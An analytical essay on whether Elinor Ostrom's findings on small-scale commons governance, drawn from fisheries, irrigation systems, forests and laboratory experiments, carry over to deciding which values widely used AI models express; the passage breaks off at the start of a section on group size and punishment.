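# Whether findings on small-scale commons governance transfer to global AI value-setting

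## What did Ostrom find, and why is it applied to AI values?

Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012) was an American political scientist who studied how people manage shared resources such as fishing grounds, irrigation canals, forests and groundwater. She and her colleagues collected many cases in which the users had made rules, monitored one another and punished cheats, sometimes for centuries. Economists of her day had mostly expected such resources to be ruined unless a government or private owner took charge. She shared the 2009 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences for this work.

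Ostrom's work now also comes up in a debate about who should decide which values an artificial intelligence (AI) model expresses, when people in nearly every country use the same few models. Whether lessons from villages apply at that scale depends on what she showed, and the people who cite her do not always mean the same finding.

### The tragedy of the commons

The biologist Garrett Hardin made famous the expectation that people will ruin a resource they share. *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) describes a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from selling it, so Hardin put his gain at nearly +1. Everyone who uses the pasture shares the damage from the extra grazing, so the herdsman bears only a fraction of −1. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals.

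Suppose ten herdsmen share the pasture, and an extra animal is worth 1 to its owner but does damage worth 2, spread evenly over the ten. The owner gains 1 and loses 0.2. If all ten add an animal, each gains 1 and loses 2, so everyone is worse off than if nobody had. Yet no herdsman can help himself by holding back, because he would give up his gain of 1 and still suffer the damage from the other nine animals.

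Hardin thought that pollution worked the same way in reverse, with people putting something bad into a commons instead of taking something good out. He proposed private property for pasture, and coercive laws or taxes for air and water, which can't easily be fenced. The only coercion he recommended was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected", which leaves considerable room for users to make their own rules. But Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues, including Ostrom, write in *The Drama of the Commons* that readers usually drew the narrower conclusion that only coercion works and only the state can supply it. In the 1960s and 1970s many governments, especially in developing countries, took over forests, pastures and inshore fisheries. The results were sometimes disastrous, because the governments often lacked the means to guard what they had taken.

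### Open access and the governed commons

Hardin's pasture has no rules, anyone may enter, the herdsmen do not talk to each other, and nobody tries to change the arrangement. Ostrom's *Reformulating the Commons* (2000) lists these among the assumptions of the conventional theory of shared resources. She thought the theory works well where these assumptions hold, and she granted that tropical deforestation and the collapse of the California sardine fishery had seemed to confirm it. She objected to applying it where they do not hold.

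The objection rests on a distinction between open access, where anybody may use a resource without limit, and common property, where a known group holds the resource jointly, keeps outsiders out and limits what its members take. Many real commons are of the second kind. Several scholars had pressed this distinction before Ostrom, including the economists Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop, who wrote in 1975 that "common property is not everyone's property". Hardin later partly accepted it. In an article on Econlib, an economics website, he wrote that an "unmanaged" commons ends in ruin, a qualifier he had not used in his 1968 argument.

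Researchers therefore keep the resource apart from the rules that people apply to it. A common-pool resource has two features whatever the rules are: it is costly to keep people out, and what one person takes is no longer there for the next. Costly exclusion invites free riding, which means taking the benefit of others' restraint or contribution without giving one's own. Depletion through use creates the danger of overuse. A public good such as scientific knowledge or a radio broadcast shares only the difficulty of exclusion, since one listener leaves just as much for the others. These are matters of degree, and technology can shift them. Barbed wire made it far cheaper to keep strangers off rangeland. (It is doubtful that a model's values are something that use can deplete.)

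According to the conventional theory, users should not be able to write rules. Rules benefit everyone in the group, including those who did nothing to create them, so users can free ride by leaving the work to others. They can do the same with monitoring and punishing. Ostrom called these second-level and third-level dilemmas, and people who cannot solve the original problem should not be able to solve these either. Yet some groups, including Nepali irrigators, had solved them.

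### The eight design principles

Ostrom first looked for particular rules that successful groups had in common, and had to give up. The cases that her team examined contained 27 different rules about who could become a user and 112 about what users might take, when and where. None of them went reliably with success. So she moved up a level and asked what broader features the long-lasting systems had and the failed ones lacked. Her answer, which she published in 1990, was a list of eight design principles:

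1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where the resource ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and users' benefits are in proportion to what they contribute.
3. Most people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. The people who monitor the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious violations (graduated sanctions).
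6. Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home.
7. Outside governments let the users make their own rules.
8. Where the resource is part of something larger, local rule-making bodies sit inside larger ones, each handling problems of its own scale (nested institutions).

Ostrom did not suppose that fishers or herders had such a list in mind. The word "design" confused many readers, and she later wondered whether "best practices" would have been a better term. "Self-governance" means that the users of a resource do the rule-making, monitoring and enforcement themselves, but they can still live under a state, as the last two items imply. The groups on which Ostrom based her list mostly lived under governments that left them alone, and sometimes under governments that helped.

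### Polycentric governance

Polycentric governance, the idea that AI writers find most attractive, is governance by several centres of authority that decide independently but take account of one another. It came from work on American metropolitan areas rather than fisheries. In 1961 Vincent Ostrom, Elinor's husband, wrote about these areas with Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren. Each area was a patchwork of cities, counties and special districts, which reformers called chaos and wanted to merge. The three replied that many formally independent centres might still work as a system if they took account of one another by competing, signing contracts, or taking their conflicts to a central forum. Whether the centres in a given area did so had to be checked case by case.

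Elinor Ostrom tested the idea on police forces in the 1970s. She and her colleagues found no case in which a large centralised department outperformed smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods across several indicators. But efficiency was higher where only a few producers ran services such as radio communication and crime laboratories, so the best scale depended on the task.

Local self-governance concerns who makes the rules within a group, whereas polycentricity concerns how several authorities relate to one another. An isolated village can govern itself without belonging to any wider system, and a set of ministries, companies and regulators can be polycentric while the people they affect have no vote in any of them. McGinnis (2016), in *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice*, explicitly allows for centres whose decision-makers do not belong to the group for which they decide.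 He also explains that the two ideas became linked because Elinor Ostrom concluded that community self-governance was likely to last only within a broader polycentric system.

McGinnis's own definition of polycentric governance has three parts. The structure is several authorities with overlapping jurisdictions, the process is mutual adjustment among them, and the outcome is a stable social order that captures efficiencies of scale and supports self-governance. Including the outcome makes the definition hard to use as evidence, because if a system counts as polycentric only when it turns out well, polycentric governance cannot fail. McGinnis recognizes this problem and separates the ideal from the practice. He also notes that, for explanation, the results only have to differ from those of a simpler arrangement, for better or worse. A fair test has to identify polycentric systems by their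 structure and process, and then examine their outcomes.

### How an AI model gets its values

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns to produce text from a vast body of existing text. Here, a model's values are those its behaviour expresses through what it refuses, how it handles a moral dispute and whose instructions it prioritises. AI value-setting covers both the choices that determine these values and who makes those choices.

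The choices begin with the training data. The developer picks the text, filters some of it out and may give other parts extra weight. The millions of people who wrote the text influenced the result but made none of these choices.

In the next stage, human feedback, people compare and rank the model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answers they ranked higher. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) observe in *Positive Alignment* that this mechanism does not favor any particular value system. It passes on whatever preferences the rankings contain. The developer chooses the raters and tells them what to look for.

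Developers also publish written rules for how their models should act. Anthropic calls its rules for Claude a constitution. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), who list "several Claude models" among their co-authors, write in *Claude's Constitution* that the text plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes the model's behaviour. Fortune (2026) reported that the model critiques and revises its own answers during training using the written principles, so the company does not depend on human feedback alone. The principles in an earlier version, from 2023, came from sources as different as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service.

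OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its rules the Model Spec. Any employee may propose a change, dozens of people have written parts of it, and staff from several departments approve the final text, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The company also collects public comments and credits them with many revisions, but it makes the final decisions.

Finally, the businesses that build products on a model can adjust it, and so can the people who use those products. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) separates fixed rules from defaults that businesses or users may override. For example, the model should generally insult a user who asks it to, but it should refuse to help a user build a bomb, whatever the business would prefer. Anthropic likewise distinguishes between itself, the "operators" who build on its models, and the end users.

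With a closed model, one company sets the outer limits and everyone else chooses within them. Open-weight models are an exception, because their developers publish the parameters and anyone with the skill and hardware can retrain them towards other values. Governments can also set limits. Chinese law, as Laukkonen and colleagues note, requires generative AI to align with "core socialist values". Written rules don't settle how a model behaves, either. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, partly because training lags behind the text and partly because training can have unintended effects. Still, a handful of companies hold much of the authority over AI values. Ostrom's work seems to offer a precedent for people who are uneasy about that and want order without a single central authority.

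### Three claims that need separate evidence

People draw three claims from her work: that groups can govern themselves without a central authority, that the eight principles predict which groups will succeed, and that many linked centres of authority outperform a single centre. Any of these could be true while the others are false. For example, villages might govern themselves well for reasons the eight principles don't cover, and several governments might manage a river better than one would, even if none of them consults the people who fish in it.

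A few good cases are enough to show that self-governance is possible, because the opposing view was that it does not happen. Ostrom concluded only that her cases limit how far the conventional theory generalises, and that the theory still applies where its assumptions hold. Her cases do not show that self-governance is likely in a new setting. Extending even this limited claim about possibility to AI would require an example of a group, perhaps of developers or users, that has made rules about the values of models and enforced them on its own members without a central authority to compel it. A company that writes rules for its own product does not qualify, because it is an owner managing its property.

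Ostrom derived the principles from systems whose outcomes she already knew, so they may fit those cases better than new ones. To test whether the principles predict success, researchers have to score them in both successes and failures, preferably before knowing which is which. Applying this test to AI first requires defining what the principles refer to. People in a fishing village know who fishes there and what counts as taking too much, but for a model with hundreds of millions of users, it is unclear who would be inside the boundary or what offence a graduated sanction would punish. Researchers can compare AI arrangements that have most of the eight features with those that have few only after someone has settled these questions.

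Testing the claim that many centres outperform one requires comparing the two arrangements on the same problem. Much of the commons evidence does not make that comparison. If canals run by farmers do better than canals run by the state, that suggests that farmers manage canals better than officials do, but it is little evidence about the right number of authorities. The police studies are more relevant because they compared large departments with small ones in similar neighbourhoods. McGinnis reports that residents of the more polycentric areas were more satisfied with their security and with how the police treated their community. But those departments all worked within one country, under a common constitution and courts.

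This comparative claim is the one AI writers now cite Ostrom for. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) draw on her to argue that users, app developers, platforms and regulators should share authority over AI behaviour. Laukkonen and colleagues cite her in support of many legitimate centres of oversight instead of a single chokepoint. A direct test would compare models whose values are set by many bodies with models whose values are set by one, using an agreed measure of which turned out better. The residents of two suburbs can at least agree that they want fewer burglaries, but people who disagree about what values a model should have will often disagree about the measure too.

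## How strong is the evidence from fisheries, irrigation systems and forests?

*Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) draws heavily on other people's fieldwork and archival research. It compares groups that sustained a shared resource with groups that did not, and one group that failed had rules roughly as ingenious as any used by the groups that succeeded.

### Alanya: a lottery for fishing sites

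About 100 people fished the inshore waters of Alanya, on Turkey's Mediterranean coast, when Fikret Berkes studied them. Many worked two or three to a boat, and half belonged to a local cooperative. In the early 1970s they were fighting over the best spots, sometimes violently, and competition raised everyone's costs. Members of the cooperative began a rota for the spots, which took more than ten years of trial and error to get right.

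Every September the fishers listed everyone with a licence, including those outside the cooperative. They also listed every usable site by name, with sites spaced so that a net at one would not block fish heading for the next. Each fisher then drew a site by lot. From September to January everyone moved one site east each day, and from January to May one site west, because the fish migrate along the coast and then turn back. This gave every boat the same chance at the best sites.

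Enforcement took very little effort. A fisher whose turn it was at a rich site was sure to arrive early, so anyone who tried to take the site would meet the person with the most reason to object. The other fishers would back the rightful holder because the same rule protected their own turns at the rich sites. They settled the few breaches at the local coffeehouse. The state had a small role. The fishers left a copy of the list with the mayor and the local police, and national law gave cooperatives some authority over "local arrangements".

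Ostrom nevertheless called the arrangement fragile, because it had no rule to limit how many people could fish. According to the SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery*, a case file from Arizona State University, 37 boats shared 34 sites in 1983 and 40 boats shared 37 sites in 1985. Fishers who drew no site waited until the rotation gave them one, which works when there are three more boats than sites but would not have worked with thirty more. The file, last updated in November 2025, reports that no later information about the fishery was found, so it is unclear whether the rotation survived.

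### Valencia: a court for water

The record from Valencia is far longer. In 1435, 84 irrigators from two canals near the city met to approve written rules, and many of their customs were already old. Farmers on these canals still elected their own officials and settled their own disputes when Ostrom wrote. The irrigated plain covers 16,000 hectares, and more than 80% of the farms are smaller than one hectare, so the users must number in the thousands.

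The right to water goes with the land, in proportion to its area. When the river is low, as it usually is, the farmers along a canal open their gates in a fixed order, generally from the head of the canal to the tail. Each takes as much as his crops need without wasting any, and a farmer who isn't ready when the water arrives waits for the next round. In a severe drought, the canal's officials decide how long each turn lasts and favour the crops that most need water.

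The farmers on each canal elect a chief officer, the syndic, who must farm land that the canal serves. He employs guards to patrol the canal. Farmers waiting for their turn watch both the guards and whoever is ahead of them. Every Thursday morning the syndics of seven canals sit as a court outside the cathedral. They hear cases without lawyers, in front of many onlookers. The syndic whose canal is involved takes no part in the judgment, and the others decide on the spot, applying that canal's rules.

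To gauge how well people obeyed the rules, Ostrom used books of fines that survive for 1443 and 1486 from Castellón, a district with a similar system. The guards and courts imposed 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486, of which roughly 200 a year were for taking water illegally. Castellón had about 1,000 households, and each would have had about 25 chances a year to steal water, so thefts were recorded on 0.8% of 25,000 chances. The guards surely missed some, but even four times as many thefts would come to only about 3%. The estimate assumes that a farmer was tempted in every rotation, including those when his fields were wet. Most fines were a few pennies, although the rules allowed much more, and two-thirds of the people fined in a year did not appear in the book again.

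### Mawelle: good rules and too many nets

Mawelle, a village at the southern tip of Sri Lanka, had about 300 fishers when Paul Alexander studied it around 1971. Most used beach seines, nets half a mile long that take at least eight men to haul in. The beach had room for only two at a time, so the villagers followed a fixed sequence that determined when each net could be launched from either side of the bay. Three murders took place in the village during Alexander's stay, but he never saw a dispute about whose net came next.

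The growing number of nets ruined them. Each net had eight shares, and a man usually owned one. With 20 nets, one share brought in 1/160 of the village's catch. If he left it to two sons jointly, each would get 1/320. But if one son kept the old share and the other helped to build a 21st net, each would get 1/168. The new net almost doubled what the sons could expect and slightly reduced every other family's share. Herders in Hardin's pasture have the same incentive to add animals.

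A 1933 law capped the nets at the 32 then in use, but officials did not enforce it. A new road, an ice factory and a fourfold rise in fish prices made nets more attractive, and by 1945 there were 71. The villagers petitioned repeatedly for a limit and in 1946 got one, at 77, which slowed the growth for nearly two decades. Then two faction leaders used political connections to register 24 more, bringing the total to 108. The other fishers tried to keep the new nets out by restarting the sequence just before the new nets' turn. In 1966 this led to a brawl at sea, and armed police stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets got their turn. By 1971 the average net, which cost about three times a household's annual income, went into the water seven times a year.

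The villagers understood how the extra nets were harming them. They could run a rota but could not close the fishery. When they tried, the state sided with the newcomers. Alanya had no limit on entry either, and its rota may have worked partly because few outsiders wanted to join. If so, luck partly explains why Alanya succeeded and the villagers failed.

### Did Ostrom pick winners?

Ostrom acknowledged that she chose her long-lived cases because they had lasted while others had failed. Long-lasting cases alone cannot test her eight design principles, so she also scored several failures against them. None of the failures had more than three of the eight, while the systems she rated robust had every principle that applied to them. Those perfect scores are not independent evidence for the principles, because she derived the list from the same systems. She also knew which systems had failed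 when she scored them, which may have influenced the scores. She called the list "still quite speculative" and declined to say that any of the principles was necessary.

Drawing principles from cases is a normal way to start, provided that someone then tests them on different cases. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, graded 91 studies published since Ostrom's book from one (highly unsupportive of the principles) to five (highly supportive). The average was 3.73. Most of the criticism came from nine theoretical papers, which averaged 2.33, while the 82 studies with data averaged about 3.9.

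The reviewers also coded 77 individual cases, including failures, for whether each principle was present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term. A case supported a principle if both were true or neither was. Every principle had at least twice as many cases for it as against it. For seven of the eight, a split that uneven would occur less than 5% of the time if the principle were unrelated to success. Nested institutions met only a looser 10% threshold. That may just be because fewer cases had information about nesting, but it is a problem that the evidence is weakest here, because nesting is how a local system is supposed to grow into a larger one.

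This is decent support, and it partly answers the objection that the principles merely describe the cases they came from. The 31 studies that never mentioned the principles were, if anything, slightly more favourable than the 60 that did, which eases the worry that researchers who set out to test Ostrom's list tended to find it. The reviewers worked at Indiana University, Ostrom's institution, but when two of them disagreed about a study's grade, they recorded the lower one.

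Other weaknesses are harder to fix. Researchers write about communities that interest them, so the 77 published cases are not a random sample of the world's commons. The reviewers relied on each author's judgment of success, and they too studied outcomes that had already happened. Most of the cases also lacked information on some of the principles, so the reviewers had to test each principle separately. If villages with good monitoring also tend to have clear boundaries, separate tests can link both principles to success when only one contributes to it.

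### Farmers' canals and government canals in Nepal

*Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999) reports figures from W. F. Lam's study of irrigation in Nepal, which allow a comparison between 97 systems owned by farmers and 21 owned by the government. The measure is cropping intensity, which is 100% if all the land is in full use for one season and 200% if it is in full use for two.

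| Part of the system | Farmer-owned (97) | Government-owned (21) |
|---|---|---|
| Head end, near the source | 246% | 208% |
| Tail end, furthest from the source | 237% | 182% |

The farmers' canals did better than the government's at both the head and the tail, and differences of this size would rarely arise by chance. Farmers at the tail get only the water that those upstream leave them, so they are the first to suffer if the rules for sharing it break down. The tail was 9 percentage points behind the head on the farmers' canals and 26 points behind on the government's. The farmers achieved these results with dams of mud, stone and timber, while the government systems had concrete and steel headworks to divert water from the river into the canal.

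Lam's regression partly addresses the possibility that farmers had easier sites. It controlled for system size, land slope, variation in farmers' incomes, and access to other water sources. Government ownership and modern headworks were still each associated with less water reaching the tail end. But the regression could adjust only for measured differences. The government may have stepped in where farmers had already failed to organise, and farmers' canals that collapsed long ago could not be counted. Either would make farmer management look more effective than it is. If most of the 21 government systems had modern headworks, it is also hard to separate the harm done by government ownership from the harm done by the headworks.

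The Chiregad canal system partly addresses the problem of unequal sites, because the land was the same before and after the change in management. The government built it to replace five systems that farmers had owned. Its designers concentrated on the engineering and did not study the farmers' rules for sharing water. The new system never supplied more than two of the five villages reliably, and farm output fell below its level under the farmers. However, this is a single case and may not be typical.

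Ostrom and colleagues also cite satellite evidence from the grasslands of northern Asia. About a tenth of the pasture had degraded in the Mongolian part, where herders kept their group property and moved with the seasons. The figure was more than a third in the Chinese part and about three-quarters in the Russian part, where states had imposed collective farms with permanent settlements. The contrast is striking, but the three countries also differed in many other ways.

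### Do the rules cause the success?

A community that trusts its members may find it easier both to write rules and to avoid overfishing. The rules would then occur alongside success without causing much of it. Bodrum, another Turkish fishery, shows how hard it can be to tell whether rules affected the outcome. It had none of the eight principles and it failed. It also had about 400 fishers, a fleet of trawlers that the government had encouraged, a tourist trade that brought in charter boats, and six groups with different interests. Ostrom declined to blame any single cause. The lack of rules may have ruined the fishery, or the group's size and divisions may have both ruined the fishery and kept the group from making rules.

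Places that changed their rules are more informative. When Nepal nationalised its forests, villagers began to overcut communal woodland they had previously looked after, apparently because they felt it was no longer theirs and did not trust the government to manage it. In 1978 the government started to hand forest land back, and Ostrom reports encouraging results for reforestation. The villagers were much the same people throughout, so a lasting difference in trust or local culture cannot easily explain both changes. However, no matched group of forests stayed under village control for comparison, and other things in Nepal were changing too.

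A randomised trial deals with this by letting chance decide which communities get a new institution. Slough, Rubenson and colleagues (2021), in *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*, brought together trials in six countries across Africa, Asia, and Latin America and the Caribbean. All six concerned monitoring. EGAP's *Citizen Monitoring and Natural Resource Management* (2020), from the research network that coordinated the work, explains that the teams gave community monitors more duties and resources, then looked at whether people used or damaged the resource less. They did use it less, and significantly so, according to EGAP's brief of the same title as the paper. Users also knew more about how to manage the resource and were more satisfied with it. (A significant effect is one that is unlikely to be due to chance. It need not be large.)

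These trials are the best evidence that one of the eight principles, monitoring, has an effect. Random assignment rules out the explanation that only close-knit villages bother to monitor. But outsiders introduced the monitoring, whereas Valencian farmers hired their own guards. UMBC's *A new approach to environmental research may improve global management* (2021), a university news item about one co-author's work, describes the feature under test as "externally supported, technology-facilitated community monitoring". The trials show that monitoring can help people who did not invent it, but they leave open whether a group would set it up and pay for it unprompted. They do not test the other seven principles.

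Communities also have to adopt monitoring for it to help. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* describes a field experiment in the state of Ceará that offered monitoring to 80 communities. Few adopted it, despite careful preparation. Adoption was less likely where leaders or residents found it difficult to coordinate, and physical barriers also hindered it. Groundwater is also difficult to measure, whereas at Alanya anyone could see a boat in the wrong place. Monitoring could therefore work in the communities that adopt it and still disappoint as a policy because too few do.

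### How far the local evidence goes

The evidence firmly supports the claim that groups can govern themselves without a central authority running the resource. Valencia alone comes close to establishing it, and *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1999) cites field studies from all parts of the world in which users had devised their own arrangements. How often groups succeed is unknown, because nobody has counted all those that tried. The state is also usually involved. It gave the Alanya cooperative some legal standing, and in Mawelle it defeated the villagers' attempt to limit their own fishery.

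The claim that the eight principles predict success has moderate support. The principles are associated with success in cases that Ostrom had not used, and there is experimental evidence that monitoring has an effect. But "predict" is too strong a word, because both Ostrom and Cox and colleagues scored systems whose outcomes were already known. It is reasonable to worry about a fishery that follows only two of the principles, but the evidence gives much less reason to promise that adding the other six would make it succeed.

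The claim that many linked centres of authority outperform one has much less support. The Nepali data compare farmers with officials, and the trials compare more monitoring with less, so neither tests it directly. The closest test in Ostrom's book comes from groundwater in southern California. Around Los Angeles, water users settled their rights basin by basin, and the polycentric system that developed had lasted 30 or 40 years when she wrote. In the Mojave region of neighbouring San Bernardino County, officials tried to settle rights for the whole area through a single agency. The lawsuit to settle them began in 1966 and stalled in 1974, and the overpumping continued.

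Ostrom put much of the blame on the attempt to manage such a varied region through a single agency. She may well have been right, but several small agencies might have failed there too. The county is larger than nine American states and sits on fifteen separate basins, and its residents could not agree on whether some of those basins were short of water.

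## Which causes of local success depend on a small group?

The fishers of Alanya, and even the thousands of farmers around Valencia, are few compared with the people who use a popular AI model. If the fishers and farmers succeeded only because everyone knew everyone else, their success is poor evidence about larger groups. But people may hold back from overusing a shared resource because they expect to keep dealing with each other, know that others are watching, care about their reputation, have made a promise, or fear a fine. Some of these reasons weaken much faster than others as a group grows.

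### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose each member of a hypothetical group of N gives up 1 unit per round to obey a rule. Each act of compliance creates 3 units of benefit, which the whole group shares equally. If everyone complies, each member receives 3 units and gives up 1, for a net gain of 2 per round.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, so a payoff in the next round is worth 90% of the same payoff now. A payoff of 2 in every round is then worth 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 and so on, which adds up to 20. Of that total, 2 comes from the present round and 18 from later rounds.

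A member who quietly breaks the rule saves 1 but also loses his own share of the benefit he would have created, which is 3/N. His gain is therefore 1 − 3/N. Suppose that the others stop cooperating for good if they detect the violation, so that he loses the 18. If p is the probability of detection, compliance pays when

18p > 1 − 3/N

With five members, a cheater gains 0.4, so p has to exceed about 2.2%. With 1,000 members, he gains 0.997, so p has to exceed about 5.5%. The threshold stays below 5.6% for a group of any size, because a cheater can't gain more than the 1 he saves.

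A group 200 times as large needs only two and a half times the detection rate, so size alone does little harm here. It matters more whether anyone sees the violation and whether members believe the threat, and a large group can have trouble with both.

Members who cannot watch each other and see only their own benefit can detect a violation only when that benefit drops. One violation in a group of five cuts everyone's benefit from 3 to 2.4, which they would surely notice. In a group of 1,000, it cuts the benefit from 3 to 2.997, which would be indistinguishable from normal variation in a real fishery or canal.

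The threat is also harder to believe in a larger group. If cooperation ends, every other member also loses 18. The four others in the small group would give up 72 between them to punish one cheat, while the 999 others in the large group would give up nearly 18,000 to punish someone who had gained less than 1.

Honest mistakes make this worse. Suppose each member forgets to comply 1% of the time, and the group detects violations at just the threshold rate. The chance that a detected slip ends cooperation in any given round is about 0.1% for the group of five and 42% for the group of 1,000.

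Real people don't seem to behave this way. Ostrom reports that participants in her laboratory experiments paid to punish cheats, and even overdid it, but did not abandon cooperation for good after a breach. According to *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation*, people also usually see punishing everyone for one person's offence as unfair, and it can weaken their motivation to comply.

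A penalty that falls only on the violator is more believable. In the example, a fine of 10 would be enough if the chance of detection exceeded 4% in the group of five or about 10% in the group of 1,000, and everyone else could keep cooperating. But somebody would have to take on the burden of imposing the fine, which the simple threat doesn't include.

### Expected future dealings

The 18 in the example is what a member stands to lose, and it depends on how much he expects from the future. If the discount factor is 0.5 instead of 0.9, perhaps because members often move away, future cooperation is worth only 2. The required detection rate then rises to 20% for the group of five and about 50% for the group of 1,000. In this example, lowering the discount factor raises the required detection rate far more than adding 995 members does.

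People do cooperate less when they know a relationship is about to end. Ostrom (2005) describes an experiment by Dickhaut and colleagues in which an investor could send up to $10 to a stranger, the experimenter tripled the money, and the stranger decided how much to send back. Each of 23 pairs played twice and knew that the second round was the last. In the first round, 20 of the strangers returned more than the investor had sent. Nineteen of those 20 investors sent money again, but this time only seven of them made a profit. The people and the payoffs were the same in both rounds, but in the second they had no further round to look ahead to.

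Members of a larger group are less likely to deal with the same person again, although group size does not directly change how long they will need the resource. A farmer whose land lies on a canal will still need its water in ten years, whether he has 50 neighbours or 5,000. But if each member meets one other at random per round, any two members of a five-person group meet every four rounds on average, compared with every 999 rounds in a group of 1,000. Personal retaliation is almost useless at that rate, so a large group needs some way for a third person to learn about an offence and respond.

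### Mutual monitoring

If Alanya had ten times as many boats and ten times as many fishing sites, a fisher who took a site out of turn would be about as likely to run into the person whose turn it was. Detection there depends on how many people can see a given violation and have a reason to object, and that number need not fall as the group grows.

Contributions can fall when each member sees only a small part of what the others do. *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism* (Xu, Cadsby and colleagues, 2011) summarises an experiment by Carpenter that compared groups of five and ten people who could punish each other. Punishment raised contributions at both sizes, but limits on who could observe whom could lower them. These limits would presumably matter more in a group of thousands, where each member can't observe most of the others anyway.

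A larger group can also hire a guard to keep watch. If the guard costs 1,000 a year, each of five farmers would pay 200, while each of 1,000 farmers would pay only 1. But farmers in the larger group may find it easier to avoid paying, since the guard will keep his job even if one contribution is missing. Groups of that size can solve this problem, as Valencia's farmers did when they employed guards.

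Technology can also help. Ostrom and colleagues wrote in 1999 that groups relying on shared norms once had to stay small, but that citizen-band radios, tracking devices and the internet now let large groups monitor each other. That is plausible for boats, which a tracking device can follow, but technology helps less with conduct that leaves no visible trace.

### Reputation

A good reputation is valuable because other people will cooperate with someone they trust. Ostrom and colleagues divide the users of a commons into those who never cooperate, those who cooperate only if they are sure that free riders will not exploit them, those who cooperate first in the hope that others will follow, and perhaps a few altruists. Many of the cautious users can start to cooperate if they know whom to trust, as they usually do in a village.

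Reputation depends on group size more than the other causes do, at least when people rely on memory alone. A group of five contains ten pairs, and each member can easily remember how the other four behaved. A group of a thousand contains 499,500 pairs. Beyond some point nobody can know everyone, so people have to judge one another by records, such as credit histories or online seller ratings. This works only if someone keeps the records and people believe them.

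How fast the group grows matters too. Ostrom and colleagues give the example of personal watercraft in the United States, whose annual sales rose from about 50,000 to over 150,000 in ten years and brought new users into conflict with other boaters, fishers and homeowners. Newcomers have no local reputation and may not know the rules. Established users who feel threatened may then stop enforcing their own restraint, or join the rush to use up the resource. If the group grew to the same size over a century, newcomers would have time to learn the customs, and there could be much less trouble.

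### Communication and sanctions in the laboratory

Field studies can rarely separate the effects of talk and punishment, because villagers do both. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) separated them by testing communication alone, sanctions alone, and one round of communication followed by repeated chances to sanction.

Ostrom describes the set-up and results of these experiments at Indiana University in her 1999 review. In each round, eight people each received tokens and divided them between two markets. The first paid 5 cents per token, regardless of what the others did. The second was a shared resource that paid well if the group used it lightly and badly if everyone used it heavily. Participants played 20 to 30 rounds for real money.

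In the version with ten tokens each, a player who avoided the shared market would earn 50 cents a round. The group would earn the most by putting in 36 tokens in total, which would give each player an average of 91 cents. But players who thought only of their own earnings would put in a total of 64 and make 66 cents each. They would gain 16 of the 41 cents that the shared market could add, or about 40%. Game theory predicted the same result even if the players could talk, because nothing forced them to keep a promise. It also predicted that nobody would pay to punish anyone else.

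| Condition | Tokens each | Yield (% of maximum) | Broken agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 10 | 37 | – |
| No communication | 25 | −3 | – |
| Discussion before each round | 10 | close to 100 | 5% |
| Discussion before each round | 25 | 62 | 13% |
| Fines, no discussion | 25 | 39 | – |
| One discussion, then fines | 25 | 85 (69 after costs) | – |
| Group agrees on its own limits and fines | 25 | 93 | 4% |
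| Group declines to agree on them | 25 | 56 | 42% |

A negative yield means that the group earned less from the shared market than it would have earned by putting the same tokens in the safe one. Players with 25 tokens could do much more damage, and they did so when they played without talking to each other.

Discussion had a large effect even though the players were strangers and their decisions stayed anonymous. After each round players learned only the group's total, so they could tell that somebody had broken the agreement but not who. They scolded the unknown culprit anyway. One complained that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon", and remarks like that were often enough to get the culprit to keep the agreement again. Since nobody could build a personal reputation for keeping promises, reputation cannot explain most of the improvement.

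Fines without discussion did poorly. Players paid between 5 and 20 cents to fine someone between 10 and 80 cents. They mostly fined the heaviest users, but some players who had been fined retaliated against light users they suspected of fining them. The yield rose to 39%, but the fees and fines cancelled the gain. A single discussion beforehand made fines much more useful. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010), a press release on a later experiment that Ostrom helped to run, gives a similar result in its title.

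The best results with 25 tokens came from groups that set their own limits and fines, but that experiment had only six groups, four of which reached an agreement. Those four may have been more cooperative to begin with, in which case the agreement caused only part of the gap between their 93% and the other two groups' 56%.

Who chooses the penalty also seems to matter. In Fehr and Rockenbach's version of the investment experiment, investors could state how much they wanted back, and some could threaten a fine if they did not get it. Ostrom reports that 79% of recipients returned something when no fine was available, against 42% when the investor had the option. Recipients returned the most when an investor could have threatened a fine but didn't. She took this as evidence that people resent penalties that others impose on them. That is a problem for a large group, where most members have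 little say in any given rule.

All the groups at Indiana had eight members, so we cannot tell directly from the results how the effect of discussion changes with group size. Janssen, Lee and Tyson list five explanations of why communication helps: it may create a group identity, help people understand the problem, reveal who is cooperative, let people commit themselves in front of each other, or build norms. Someone can explain a problem about as well on the radio as across a table, but radio is not as good for finding out who is cooperative. In an hour-long meeting, eight people can each speak for seven and a half minutes, while 1,000 people would get less than four seconds each.

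Dividing the group is one way around this. Ostrom cites George Varughese's study of a community of more than 2,500 people whose members formed an association to restore their degraded forest. They set up subcommittees so that more of them could discuss matters face to face in small groups, although the subcommittees then had to coordinate with each other.

### Can forty people punish as well as four?

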